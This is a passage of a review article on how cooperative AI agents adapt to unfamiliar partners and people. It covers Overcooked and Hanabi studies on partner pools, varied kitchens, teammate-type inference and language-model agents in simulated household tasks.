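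In the study with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. On average, they delivered more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with any other, including one trained with a model that imitates people. They also preferred the fictitious co-play agent as a partner. Removing the weaker versions from training lowered the score with people too.

The agent's own habits were less rigid. In kitchens with two pots, the shares of its use going to each pot differed by 0.11 on average, where 1 means using only one pot. The difference was 0.14 for people, while the other agents strongly preferred one pot. The agent also moved on 35% of steps, more than the others, which may mean it got stuck behind people less often. These findings show that variety changed the agent's own habits, but they don't show whether it relied less on its partner's habits.

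### What a pool leaves out

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so every partner well trained to maximize the score makes onion soup. When a person who prefers tomatoes starts a tomato soup, an agent trained with a pool of such partners, a method called fictitious co-play, spoils it. A tomato in the person's hands is a good clue to their plan, but the agent had no reason to learn it. The proposed remedy is to add training partners with their own preferences, even ones that lower the score.

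Sarkar and colleagues asked whether their agent did well with people because it had found one human-like convention or because it could handle more situations. People followed several conventions, and the convention from self-play worked well in only half of the convention-specific situations. The researchers conclude that their agent benefited both from knowing several conventions and from coping better when people departed from them.

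A larger pool can still waste training time on partners that the agent already handles well. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, instead search for partners that expose the agent's weaknesses. They train a network to generate cooperative partners, then look for ones that maximize

regret = V(partner, partner) − V(partner, agent)

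where V is the expected score of a pair. A partner has high regret if it plays well with a copy of itself but badly with the agent. A search that simply looked for low scores found useless partners, such as one that stood still in a corner.

In tests with forty people, the new agent scored 38% higher than the previous best method in a kitchen with two kinds of soup, but the difference in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant. This search should find partners whose habits contradict the agent's expectations, though Chaudhary and colleagues did not examine which habits it found.

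### Many kitchens and one partner

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested the possibility that Carroll and colleagues had left open. They trained each agent in self-play but changed the setting for every game.

In the simplest test, two agents move on an open grid with two green squares. They earn points while they stand on different green squares and receive a small penalty for every step. If the squares never move, one self-play pair may learn that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down, while another pair learns the reverse. When an agent from one pair is matched with an agent from the other, both can head for the same square.

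Jha and colleagues trained other agents with randomly placed squares and starting positions, leaving out the arrangement used for the test. With new partners, these agents scored 0.931 on a normalized scale, close to the 0.955 that a perfectly adaptable agent would get. Agents without memory failed to learn the game, which is consistent with successful agents adjusting to what their partner does.

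In another version with more ways to succeed, where the agents could use either two green squares or two pink ones, the score with new partners fell by more than half, to 0.404, though Jha and colleagues call the reduction slight. Fictitious co-play did worse, at 0.251. Agents trained in varied settings still seem to have trouble choosing among several equally good plans.

The researchers wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different Overcooked kitchens. Varied kitchens might teach general skills because a memorized route is useless when the pots and dispensers move. The cook has to find the nearest pot, check what it needs, and get around its partner wherever they meet. Like state augmentation, this gives the cook practice in many situations with a partner that behaves like the cook itself.

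Agents trained this way did better with strangers in the five original kitchens than agents trained in those kitchens, including fictitious co-play agents. In 100 other new kitchens, fictitious co-play agents scored zero. The original kitchens were only partly new to the agents trained this way, because the program made their training kitchens by rearranging equipment within the same walls. It excluded only the exact original arrangements.

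In one example from Counter Circuit, a self-play cook trained only in that kitchen had learned to go clockwise, and another had learned to go anticlockwise. They struggled to work together, but a cook trained across kitchens could work with both. It also visited more of the room and used both pots.

### Nicer partners, but not the highest scores

Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play in one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The cooks trained across kitchens had never practised in these exact kitchens, yet they scored higher with people than fictitious co-play cooks that had practised there. They scored lower than cooks trained with E3T, a method that makes the training partner partly random and trains a network to predict its actions. But people rated the cooks trained across kitchens as more adaptable, less frustrating and more enjoyable than the E3T cooks, and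 these cooks collided with people less often than any other agent did.

The researchers suggest these cooks may score less because they adapt to people who are playing badly. The cooks may also give way more often. A cook can avoid many collisions by stepping aside whenever someone is close, without predicting where that person is going. Few collisions and high ratings therefore make a cook a better partner, but they are weak evidence that it has inferred the person's plan.

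When training combined varied kitchens with a partner that acted at random half the time, the average score with unfamiliar partners in the original kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21. Random moves make a partner's habits less reliable as cues, but they also make its useful actions harder to learn from. Jha and colleagues think the combination needs larger networks and longer training.

### Varying the partner and the kitchen together

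Zhang and colleagues made the combination work by using trained partners instead of random moves. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, has two stages:

1. They train several self-play agents separately, each across many generated kitchens, and save early, middle and late versions.
2. They train a final agent with these fixed partners, again across many kitchens. The pool contains three versions of each of six partners.

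The final agent also has to predict what the game will look like one step later. A recurrent network summarizes what the agent has seen so far as a list of numbers, z. From z and the agent's own action aᶜ, another part of the network predicts the next state s′. Training minimizes the prediction loss

L_pred = E[ −log p(s′ | z, aᶜ) ]

and maximizes J − λL_pred, where J is the expected score across partners and kitchens and λ sets how much prediction counts. The loss is small when the network gives a high probability to what actually happens next. If the partner is about to drop an onion into a pot, the network can't predict the extra onion without anticipating that action. The same numbers in z also go to the part that chooses the agent's actions, so anything they contain about the partner is available for coordination.

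Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in a foraging game, where two agents earn a reward only if they both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Every method did well with familiar partners and goal locations. Ordinary self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. Agents trained in self-play across many goal locations handled new locations but did worse with new partners. When both the partner and the locations were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with both varied partners and varied locations.

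This is the clearest evidence that varied settings don't stop agents from forming conventions. Moving the goals keeps an agent from learning a fixed route, but a pair can still learn an arbitrary rule for choosing between two goals and apply it in every setting.

The same thing seems to happen in kitchens. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some of the partners trained across kitchens set off clockwise with an onion and others anticlockwise. Zhang and colleagues also measured how differently the agents in each pool acted in the same situations, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if they all act alike. It averaged 0.299 for partners trained across kitchens and 0.309 for fictitious co-play's partners, which had trained in the test kitchens. So training across kitchens had not given the agents shared norms, although some of their differences may have come from playing in unfamiliar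 kitchens.

### Results in Overcooked and with 73 people

In the five original kitchens, the new agents had the highest average score with separately trained partners, although they had not trained in those exact kitchens. They also did best when paired with agents that imitated people. In 100 other new kitchens, they outscored agents trained through self-play across multiple kitchens, while agents trained in a single kitchen failed.

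Seventy-three people then played one 200-step game with each of six kinds of agent, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The new agents scored significantly higher than all the others. People also rated them as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way.

This is good evidence that the full method helps with strangers, including people. But the study with people did not include E3T, which had outscored Jha and colleagues' agents in the same two kitchens. The comparison with Jha and colleagues' agents also changes both the pool of partners and the prediction task. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered the score with separately trained partners, so the pool does not explain all of the improvement.

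### Predicting a person's movements

Zhang and colleagues worked out what the agent expected its partner to do by comparing the partner's current position with its position in the predicted next state. This gave one of five predictions: up, down, left, right or stay. The predictions were more accurate than chance for both simulated partners and people.

How impressive this result is depends on the baseline. Random guessing among five options would be right 20% of the time, but Strouse and colleagues found that people rarely move in these games, so a program that always predicted "stay" might do well with people. Better baselines would be always predicting the partner's most common action, or predicting that the partner will repeat its last move.

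The agent's predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled people are easier to predict, which would explain the correlation even if the predictions made no difference to how the agent played. Players who coordinate well also spend less time blocking each other, which could make them more predictable. To test whether the predictions help, researchers could disrupt the information about the partner in z during a game and see whether the score falls.

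The agent's information about its partner's skill is easier to connect to its behaviour. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion, the top pot has two onions and the nearer right pot has one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, presumably because it can rely on the partner to add another onion. With a poorly trained partner, it prefers to fill the top pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

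The researchers also applied their partner-skill classifier to games with people. The people it classed as well-trained partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was loose. As in the work on emergent partner models, this result is about partners' skill, not their intentions.

None of these results shows which cue the agent uses. It could predict a movement from the partner's direction, recent steps, or what the partner carries, or from the shape of the room. The prediction loss doesn't favour grounded information over incidental cues, and it rewards the network for learning any of a partner's habits that improve its predictions.

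A more direct test would reverse only the partner's apparent direction and compare the effect on cooks trained with one partner, with many partners, and across many kitchens. If varied training weakens reliance on direction, the reversal should have less effect on the predictions and actions of cooks trained with many partners or across many kitchens. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

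### Counting what the players do for each other

An agent may score well with people without responding to them. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) measured how often one player's action made another's possible.

They describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and its effects. Two actions are interdependent if player j's action brings about something that player i's later action requires:

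add(aⱼ, at time t) ⊆ pre(aᵢ, at time t + k)

Here, *add* is the set of facts an action makes true, and *pre* is the set of facts it requires. For example, one player puts an onion on a counter, and the other picks it up. The exchange counts as constructive only if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the players don't just pass it back and forth.

The study used Counter Circuit, where one cook can make soup alone, and Forced Coordination, where neither can. Thirty-six people took part, five of them in a pilot. They played with agents from four methods that train with a pool of partners: fictitious co-play; HSP, which adds partners with preferences; MEP, which encourages variety in the pool; and COLE, which uses information about which partners are incompatible. The table shows average results per game, with the share of the person's attempted handovers that the agent didn't take up.

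| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive exchanges | Not taken up | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive exchanges | Not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, where each soup earns 20 points, the COLE pairs delivered almost four soups per game with about two constructive exchanges between the players, so they were mostly making soup separately. Scores in this kitchen correlated only weakly with constructive exchanges (r = 0.19), compared with r = 0.81 in Forced Coordination.

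The stronger correlation is little evidence of understanding, though, because making more soups necessarily takes more exchanges. In Forced Coordination, every soup needs three onions and a dish from the other side of the counter, and the averages in the table come to almost exactly four constructive exchanges per soup for every agent.

Agents with the same score can work together very differently, which is clearest when each plays with a copy of itself. In Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120 this way, but COLE averaged 10.2 constructive exchanges and HSP only 1.8.

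### Ignored onions

Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a program that kept putting onions on the middle counter for them to use. COLE ignored 89% of these offers, MEP ignored 76%, and HSP and fictitious co-play ignored them all. If both players had followed the intended plan, the COLE pair would have made about 4.4 constructive exchanges and the MEP pair 6.6. But the COLE pair made only 0.6, and the MEP pair made either 0.83 or 1.83. The paper gives both figures for MEP, and an earlier version gives 1.83.

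These agents were clearly bad at joining this plan, but it's less clear that they misread their partner. Agents trained with HSP and fictitious co-play delivered no soup. One cook can do the whole job in this kitchen, so even an agent that ignored its partner should have delivered some. The counter that kept filling with onions may have been too unfamiliar to them, or the partner may have blocked their way.

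The measure also misses some kinds of cooperation. A cook that anticipates a person's route and leaves the path clear gets no credit, because no object changes hands. The measure can also give credit to a cook that takes an onion from a counter without tracking who put it there or why. Researchers could check for this by making an onion appear on the counter while the partner is busy elsewhere. If the cook responds in the same way, it is reacting to the onion rather than to the partner.

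The measure treats an onion that a person puts on a counter as an offer to cooperate, but they might have put it down just to free their hands. The refusal rates with people may therefore be too high, though this doesn't affect the test with the scripted partner.

Biswas and colleagues did not test agents trained across kitchens, so we don't know whether those agents, which get better scores and ratings, also have more constructive exchanges with their partners. In a preliminary experiment, they added a reward for such exchanges to the training of fictitious co-play, MEP and HSP agents. Exchanges increased, and task scores stayed about the same. This suggests that the agents neglected cooperation under ordinary training because it earned no extra reward, not because they couldn't learn it. The researchers did not report whether people found the retrained agents easier to work with.

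## Can an agent work out a new teammate's habits during play?

When an agent with memory trains with varied partners, it can earn more reward by learning each partner's habits during the game. Many researchers in ad hoc teamwork build agents for this purpose. Such an agent doesn't need to know beforehand what a teammate's left turn means if it can find out early enough in the game to use the information.

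### Choosing among known types

One approach gives the agent a list of possible teammates. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, call each entry a type. A type is a complete program that takes in the history of the game and returns a probability for each action the teammate could take next. The agent starts with a prior probability P(θ) for each type θ and updates it as the teammate acts:

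Pr(θ | H) = L(H | θ) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ L(H | θ′) P(θ′)

The likelihood L(H | θ) of the history so far, H, is the product of the probabilities that type θ gave to the actions the teammate took. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, weighting each type's predictions by that type's probability.

Suppose a cook's list has three types of teammate. After facing left, the "onion" type fetches an onion 90% of the time, the "plate" type 10% of the time, and the "no habit" type 50% of the time. The cook starts by giving each type equal probability. Its teammate then faces left three times, fetching an onion the first two times and a plate the third.

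| | Onion type | No habit | Plate type | Chance that the next left turn means an onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| After the first onion | 60% | 33% | 7% | 71% |
| After the second onion | 76% | 23% | 1% | 80% |
| After the plate | 38% | 58% | 4% | 63% |

For the first trip, the likelihoods are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. They add up to 1.5, so the onion type's probability becomes 0.9 / 1.5, or 60%. The plate trip then makes "no habit" the most likely type, because that trip had a probability of only 10% under the onion type.

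Albrecht and colleagues prove that an agent using this rule eventually predicts the rest of the game accurately if its teammate keeps to one type and that type is on the list with a prior above zero. The agent may still not know which type it has met. In one of their examples, two types both cooperate for as long as the agent does and differ only in how readily they retaliate, so an agent that always cooperates predicts either type perfectly but can't tell them apart.

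### When no type fits

The update rule only compares the types on the list with one another, so an agent can become confident in a type that is wrong. Suppose the teammate always alternates between fetching an onion and fetching a plate after left turns. After ten trips, the cook in the example gives "no habit" a probability of almost 99%. It treats left turns as uninformative, although a cook that remembered the previous trip could predict the next one every time.

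The rule can also fail completely. Albrecht and colleagues describe a player that switches at random between a type that always chooses action A and one that always chooses B. Once the player has done both, each type has a likelihood of zero and the beliefs are undefined. Adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them solves this problem but creates others. If a teammate always chooses A, and the list contains "always A" and "A or B at random", the additive rule gives them probabilities of two thirds and one third, when the probability of "always A" should approach one.

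They also propose that the agent run a statistical test during play to check whether a type on its list could have produced the teammate's actions. The choice of statistics presumably affects what the test can detect. A count of onion trips wouldn't distinguish the alternating teammate from one with no habit, but a count of repeated trips would.

Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022), in *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, measured how much worse an agent does at Hanabi when its teammate's policy is missing from its list of candidates. The list had seven policies, three of them trained networks and four hand-written programs. The agent saw its teammate's actions but not its own cards, so it alternated between guessing its cards and guessing the teammate's policy. It then played the policy it had guessed most often.

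| Teammate | Score with the teammate's policy on the list | Score with that policy removed | Best score of any single remaining policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network trained with PPO | 22.96 | 10.44 | 16.41 |
| A network trained with Rainbow, another learning algorithm | 19.98 | 11.36 | 16.30 |
| Holmesbot, a hand-written program | 13.79 | 13.31 | 17.49 |

Removing Holmesbot made little difference because the list still contained Valuebot, which plays similarly. With the PPO teammate, the score fell by 12.5 points. A little over half of that loss was unavoidable, since even the best remaining policy averaged only 16.41. The agent presumably lost the other six points while choosing between policies. When it played a series of four games with the same teammate and could keep a policy that had worked, its average rose to 14.52.

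To save time, the agent permanently deletes from its list any policy that gave almost no probability to something the teammate did, which may make the agent's first game harder. Deletion is safe if the list contains the teammate's exact policy. But if the list contains only a rough match, one unusual move could eliminate the best option available.

### Compressing behaviour into a vector

*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) describes a move from fixed lists of teammate types to neural encoders, which compress a teammate's observed behaviour into a vector (a list of numbers). The designer no longer has to write down the types, and the vector can represent teammates that fall between them.

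An early example is LIAM, which Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed for agents that can't see everything their teammate sees or does. A recurrent encoder turns the agent's own observations and past actions into a vector z. During training, a second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the teammate's observation oₚ and action aₚ from z. Both networks learn by minimizing

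L = average over time steps of [ (ôₚ − oₚ)² − log p(aₚ | z) ]

where ôₚ is the reconstructed observation. The policy chooses actions from z and the agent's current observation. After training, the researchers discard the decoder, so the agent no longer needs any information from the teammate's side.

In one test, two agents each had to reach the landmark of their own colour, but each could see only the other's colour. They exchanged messages, but different teammates used different messages for the same colour. After ten time steps, the decoder recovered the agent's own colour from z more than 90% of the time.

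However, the agent acted on its early wrong guesses. In one episode its colour was red, but by step 7 the vector pointed to blue and the agent had set off for the blue landmark. It sent several different messages, saw how its teammate reacted, and turned towards the red landmark. The agent's messages therefore seem to work as experiments on the teammate. Leaving the agent's actions out of the encoder's input lowered its rewards.

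Papoudakis and colleagues tested the agent with the same ten teammate policies it had trained with. The results are good evidence that it could tell familiar teammates apart during play, but they don't show that it could learn the habits of a teammate it hadn't trained with.

### Keeping up with a teammate who changes

People often change their approach partway through a game. The update rule for fixed types gives old evidence as much weight as new, so an agent that has become sure of its teammate's type is slow to notice a change.

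In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) designed an agent called TALENTS to deal with this. They trained an encoder on recorded games between many pairs of agents to predict each agent's next task, such as picking up a plate. They grouped the encoder's vectors into clusters, each representing a strategy, and trained a cook to play with partners generated from every cluster.

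During play, TALENTS sees the state of the kitchen and what its teammate does. Each cluster c predicts the teammate's action, and the agent updates the cluster's weight w in two steps:

w̃_c = w_c p(a | c)^η / Σ_k w_k p(a | k)^η

w_c ← (1 − α) w̃_c + α / K

Here, a is the action the teammate took, K is the number of clusters, and η controls how quickly the agent learns. With η = 1, the top line is the same as the rule for types. The second line gives every cluster a small share of the total weight, so that no cluster's weight falls to almost zero.

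Suppose a cook is deciding whether its teammate is the onion type or the plate type, with no other options, and has just seen ten onion trips after left turns. If the teammate reverses its habit, a cook using the ordinary rule needs ten plate trips just to return to even odds. With η = 1 and α = 0.02 instead, the weight of the plate type rises from 1% to 10% after one plate trip, 50% after two and 89% after three. But a single out-of-character trip also lowers the cook's confidence more.

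Li and colleagues tested whether an agent can adapt to a new teammate during play by swapping its teammate for one with a different strategy halfway through a game. A version of the TALENTS agent without the sharing step kept acting on its estimate of the original teammate, and its reward dropped in the second half. In a study with 119 participants, the full TALENTS agent scored significantly higher with people than either of two comparison agents.

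TALENTS did badly in one kitchen, though: Forced Coordination, where a counter separates the two cooks. With unfamiliar agents it scored 28 there, compared with 70 for an agent trained to play one policy with all partners. Li and colleagues suspect that TALENTS prepares for a wide range of behaviour, including poor play, while this kitchen mainly requires each cook to stick to its job.

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, predict the teammate's intentions more directly. They group training partners by how well they play with one another and train a specialist policy for each group. They also train one recurrent network on all the partners and another on each group. Each network uses the positions and objects in the kitchen to estimate the probability of 44 possible intentions, such as taking an onion from the pile.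 The agent then uses the specialist for the group whose network's estimates best match those of the general network.

In six of seven fully visible kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks had a limited view, this agent did at least as well as a single policy trained with all the partners. A version that predicted which of six basic actions the teammate would take, such as moving left, instead of its intentions scored only slightly lower on average. An agent may therefore not need to know what a teammate is trying to do to recognize which group it belongs to.

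### When does a separate teammate model help?

Recurrent agents can adapt to their partners using ordinary memory, so a separate encoder has to improve on that. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, includes a careful comparison on five tasks: two Overcooked kitchens, a small version of Hanabi, and two sizes of a foraging game in which some food takes two agents to collect. The test teammates are hand-written programs, trained agents and policies based on recordings of people.

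Researchers often tune their own method more thoroughly than its rivals. To avoid this, methods of the same kind in the benchmark got the same number of training steps on each task. Up to 140 settings were also tried for each method, and the best were chosen using teammates that appeared in neither training nor the final test. Each final score is a fraction of the best known score with that teammate, so an agent isn't penalized for having a weak one.

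No algorithm was consistently the best. Fictitious co-play was among the three strongest overall, although many newer methods aim to improve on it.

The benchmark also compared an ordinary PPO agent with LIAM and MeLIBA, two methods that add a learned vector describing the teammate. All three performed similarly in the foraging game. In the kitchens, MeLIBA was clearly better than the other two. In small Hanabi, LIAM and MeLIBA did much worse than PPO. *JaxAHT* suggests that the cooks need complementary roles, so the best response changes sharply from one teammate to another. In the other games, ordinary memory may be enough, and reconstructing the teammate's behaviour may interfere with learning to score.

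This is plausible, but the kitchens differ from Hanabi in many other ways. It also seems to conflict with the poor result for TALENTS in Forced Coordination, which has the most rigid roles. TALENTS probably did poorly there because the counter already determines who does what, so identifying the teammate's role has little value. A teammate model should help most when roles matter and the teammate's behaviour is the only way to tell who has taken which role. Researchers could test this by opening a gap in the counter and leaving the rest of the kitchen unchanged.

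The Hanabi result is more troubling for this approach. Playing Hanabi well depends heavily on understanding what a particular teammate means by a hint, yet the methods designed to represent the teammate made the agents play worse.

### Learning from the history alone

In-context reinforcement learning relies on a general ability to learn from experience rather than a dedicated model of the teammate. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, chooses each action based on a long record of recent observations, actions and rewards. Its weights stay fixed, so any improvement during play has to come from that record. The approach has worked well for agents acting alone.

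*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested in-context reinforcement learning in OvercookedV2, where each cook sees only the nearby squares. The training data came from agents learning to play with 80 trained teammates. Algorithm distillation trains a transformer to reproduce this learning, from random play to skilled play. The decision-pretrained transformer learns to predict what an expert would do, given a record of play with the same teammate. A third method, based on an agent called AMAGO, uses the same data to learn to maximize reward.

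The test teammates were hand-written programs, and the agents played 100 games with each. The table gives average scores, including those of an agent that acted at random.

| Test | Algorithm distillation | Decision-pretrained transformer | AMAGO-based | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New teammates, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New teammates, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

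The agents barely improved over the 100 games. Giving them the teammate's actions, a longer history or a larger network didn't change this much.

Some of the flat results are weak evidence about adaptation. One family of teammates could make soup unaided, and pairs that included it scored between 35 and 40 in four of the six familiar kitchens even when the other cook acted at random. The agents in the training data had reached about the same scores by the end of their learning, so there may have been little room to improve. The scores that stayed at zero with less capable teammates are stronger evidence of failure.

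The trained agents also got in their teammates' way. In one new kitchen, the self-sufficient teammates scored 17.9 alongside a random cook, but only 3.3 with algorithm distillation and 2.3 with the decision-pretrained transformer. The trained agents may have been acting on habits that suited their training partners, or they may have been unable to handle an unfamiliar kitchen. The benchmark can't show which, because it tested new kitchens only with new teammates.

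### Avoiding codes instead of learning them

An agent can avoid misreading a teammate's conventions by not relying on conventions at all, which is roughly what other-play and off-belief learning encourage. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, point out that such agents fail with teammates that use specialized conventions. The agents may never have had to learn that a colour hint can mean "play your second card".

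Hammond and colleagues use other-play's relabelling to teach agents codes, whereas other-play uses it to discourage them. Their training teammates have fixed habits, so relabelling the colours turns a teammate that uses red to mean "play" into one that uses blue, and the agent gets practice with both.

One example is a two-round version of the game with ten identical levers. Each teammate has one lever it always pulls, and the agent sees which one after the first round. An agent trained with teammates that used only five of the levers between them averaged 0.6 points when tested with teammates that used all ten. In round two, it could match a lever it had seen teammates use in training but didn't copy an unfamiliar one. When the levers were relabelled during training, the agent learned to copy its teammate's lever and averaged 1.1, the highest expected score when round one is a blind guess.

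In Hanabi, relabelling raised the score with unfamiliar teammates from 13.09 to 15.40 when the agent trained with six self-play agents. But the agent gave far fewer colour hints, presumably because it couldn't predict how a new teammate would react to them, so part of the gain seems to have come from avoiding these hints rather than working out the teammate's habits. It then did worse with off-belief agents, which rely on colour hints because they know the colour of about 65% of the cards they play. The agent failed to send information its teammate needed, so this result isn't direct evidence that it misread the teammate's hints.

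### What early mistakes cost

An agent that adapts has to play while it is still learning. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) measures how much this lowers scores in Hanabi using adaptation regret, which compares an agent's scores while it adapts with an upper bound for each partner. A final score alone would not distinguish an agent that adapts in two games from one that takes two hundred.

The earlier example with two cues shows when adapting is worthwhile. A cook that goes by the item its teammate carries predicts 80% of trips correctly. A cook that knows the teammate's habit of facing left predicts 95%. If a cook guesses at random for n trips while it learns the habit, then over T trips it does better than the cautious cook only if

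0.5n + 0.95(T − n) > 0.8T

which means that T must be more than 3n. A habit that takes three trips to learn pays off in a game with ten or more.

The cook could avoid this problem by relying on the carried item until it has enough evidence about the habit. It would then predict at least as well as the cautious cook throughout. Ni and colleagues' agent takes more risk by starting every game with a randomly chosen specialist, because it has no history to use. Starting with a policy that works reasonably well with everyone might prevent some early mistakes.

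In kitchen games, an agent has many chances to observe its teammate, and a wrong guess usually wastes only a few steps. A pair that delivers ten soups in a game needs about 40 trips for onions and dishes, or 20 each. In Hanabi, hints are scarce and three misplayed cards end the game, so an agent has little evidence to learn from and a lot to lose from each mistake.

Waiting for more evidence doesn't always help, because some observations fit two explanations equally well. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who keeps leaving a bulky object for a household robot to carry. The person may have a plan for dividing the work, or may be unable to lift the object. If the robot leaves the object too, it wastes a little time if the person can lift it, but makes the task impossible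 if they can't.

One agent estimates its teammate's abilities by simulating how a task would have gone if the teammate had various abilities, then comparing the results with what happened. It did poorly on recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked, who often departed from the single plan it had simulated for each set of abilities. Its estimates improved substantially when it compared the players' behaviour with several plausible plans.

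## Do language-model agents read their partners any better?

A language model learns mainly by predicting text. To use one as an agent, researchers describe the situation in words and ask it for the next action. Two such agents have usually never trained together on the task, so neither has learned the other's incidental cues during training. But they have learned from much of the same human writing and may have picked up the same habits, which could work like conventions, even between models from different companies.

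All the models in the studies below are weaker than the best available in December 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what is now possible. The comparisons within each study are more useful.

### Watching, sharing or predicting

The most direct test of which signals help is *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026), which uses household tasks in simulated homes, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. One agent controls a robot and the other a simulated person, and the same language model runs both. The agents know the layout of the house but have to find the objects, and they can't send each other messages.

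In the basic condition, each agent learns only about the objects in its own view, including whether an agent is holding them. The researchers then tested every combination of three additions:

- **Partner's state:** while the agents are in the same room, each receives a short description of what the other is doing, such as "Picking apple_0".
- **Object knowledge:** while they are in the same room, the agents pool what they know about where objects are. Nothing marks which facts came from the partner.
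- **Prediction:** before choosing its own action, each agent has to name its partner's next one.

They ran each combination once on 1,000 tasks with each of four models. Each success rate has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, so a small difference between two runs may be due to chance.

The table shows wasted effort, which is the ratio of unnecessary rearrangements to all actions, without the prediction instruction.

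| Model | Neither addition | Partner's state | Object knowledge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3% | 58.5% | 69.6% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4% | 36.5% | 43.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3% | 33.0% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 28.1% | 34.8% | 27.5% |

Seeing the partner's state reduced wasted effort for every model but barely changed success rates. Pooling object knowledge mainly shortened episodes, by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek.

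The first addition also gave each agent whatever its partner could see at that moment, so the benefit might have come from extra information about objects. To check this, the researchers told the two Llama models where every object was at all times. Descriptions of the partner still cut wasted effort, from 60.0% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 35.6% to 31.5% for the larger one. Knowing what the partner was doing therefore seems to have helped in itself.

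These descriptions are mostly grounded information. If a partner is picking up an apple, for example, an agent should leave that apple alone whoever the partner is. The descriptions are easier to use than the facing direction that Grupen's cooks relied on, because they name the activity. Both agents always ran the same model, so the study can't show whether they would have misread a partner running a different one.

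### Objects that seem to move by themselves

The smallest model did worst when it had pooled object knowledge but no description of its partner. Its success rate fell from 60.9% to 54.3% in that condition, but was 62.3% when it had both.

Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't work out who caused the changes. For example, a cup it has never seen appears in its list of objects, but nothing indicates that its partner is already dealing with that cup, so both agents may go after it.

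Success recovered in the condition with both additions, which involves even more text. This counts against another possible explanation, that a small model struggles simply because the list of objects gets longer. Researchers could test whether the problem is attribution by labelling each pooled fact with its source. If it is, the labels should help even when the model can't see its partner.

### Recognizing an action is not anticipating one

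The agents choose their actions at different times, and one action can last for many time steps. When an agent makes a prediction, its partner is usually in the middle of something. Let a_cur be the partner's current action, a_next the one it chooses next, and â the prediction. The researchers scored each prediction in two ways:

Lenient: â is correct if â = a_cur or â = a_next

Strict: â is correct only if â = a_next

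Suppose an agent sees its partner walking through the living room and predicts that the partner will go to the table. The partner is already heading there and will next put down a cup. The prediction counts as correct under the lenient rule but not the strict one, because the agent has recognized what its partner is doing, which it could partly see, but has not anticipated the next action.

The table shows how often the robot, run by the larger Llama model, correctly predicted the type of action, such as "go to" or "pick up".

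| Information available | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in its own view | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| Objects in its own view, plus partner's state | 52.9% | 34.7% |
| All objects | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| All objects, plus partner's state | 65.6% | 43.5% |

When the robot has a limited view, seeing the partner's state adds 14.4 points, but only 7.2 under the strict rule. When the robot already knows where every object is, the gain under the strict rule disappears. The 7.2 points may therefore come largely from the partner's view of the objects, which the agent receives along with the description of the partner's state.

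Recognition is still useful without prediction. An agent that sees its partner pick up a plate can avoid going for the same plate, which may be how the descriptions reduced wasted effort.

### Telling agents to predict made them worse

The next table shows success rates without and then with the prediction instruction.

| Model | Neither addition | Partner's state | Object knowledge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
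| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 → 55.0% | 58.8 → 56.6% | 54.3 → 56.2% | 62.3 → 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 → 72.9% | 76.2 → 72.5% | 76.9 → 72.1% | 77.5 → 72.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4 → 76.0% | 81.2 → 79.1% | 79.9 → 75.8% | 81.1 → 78.6% |
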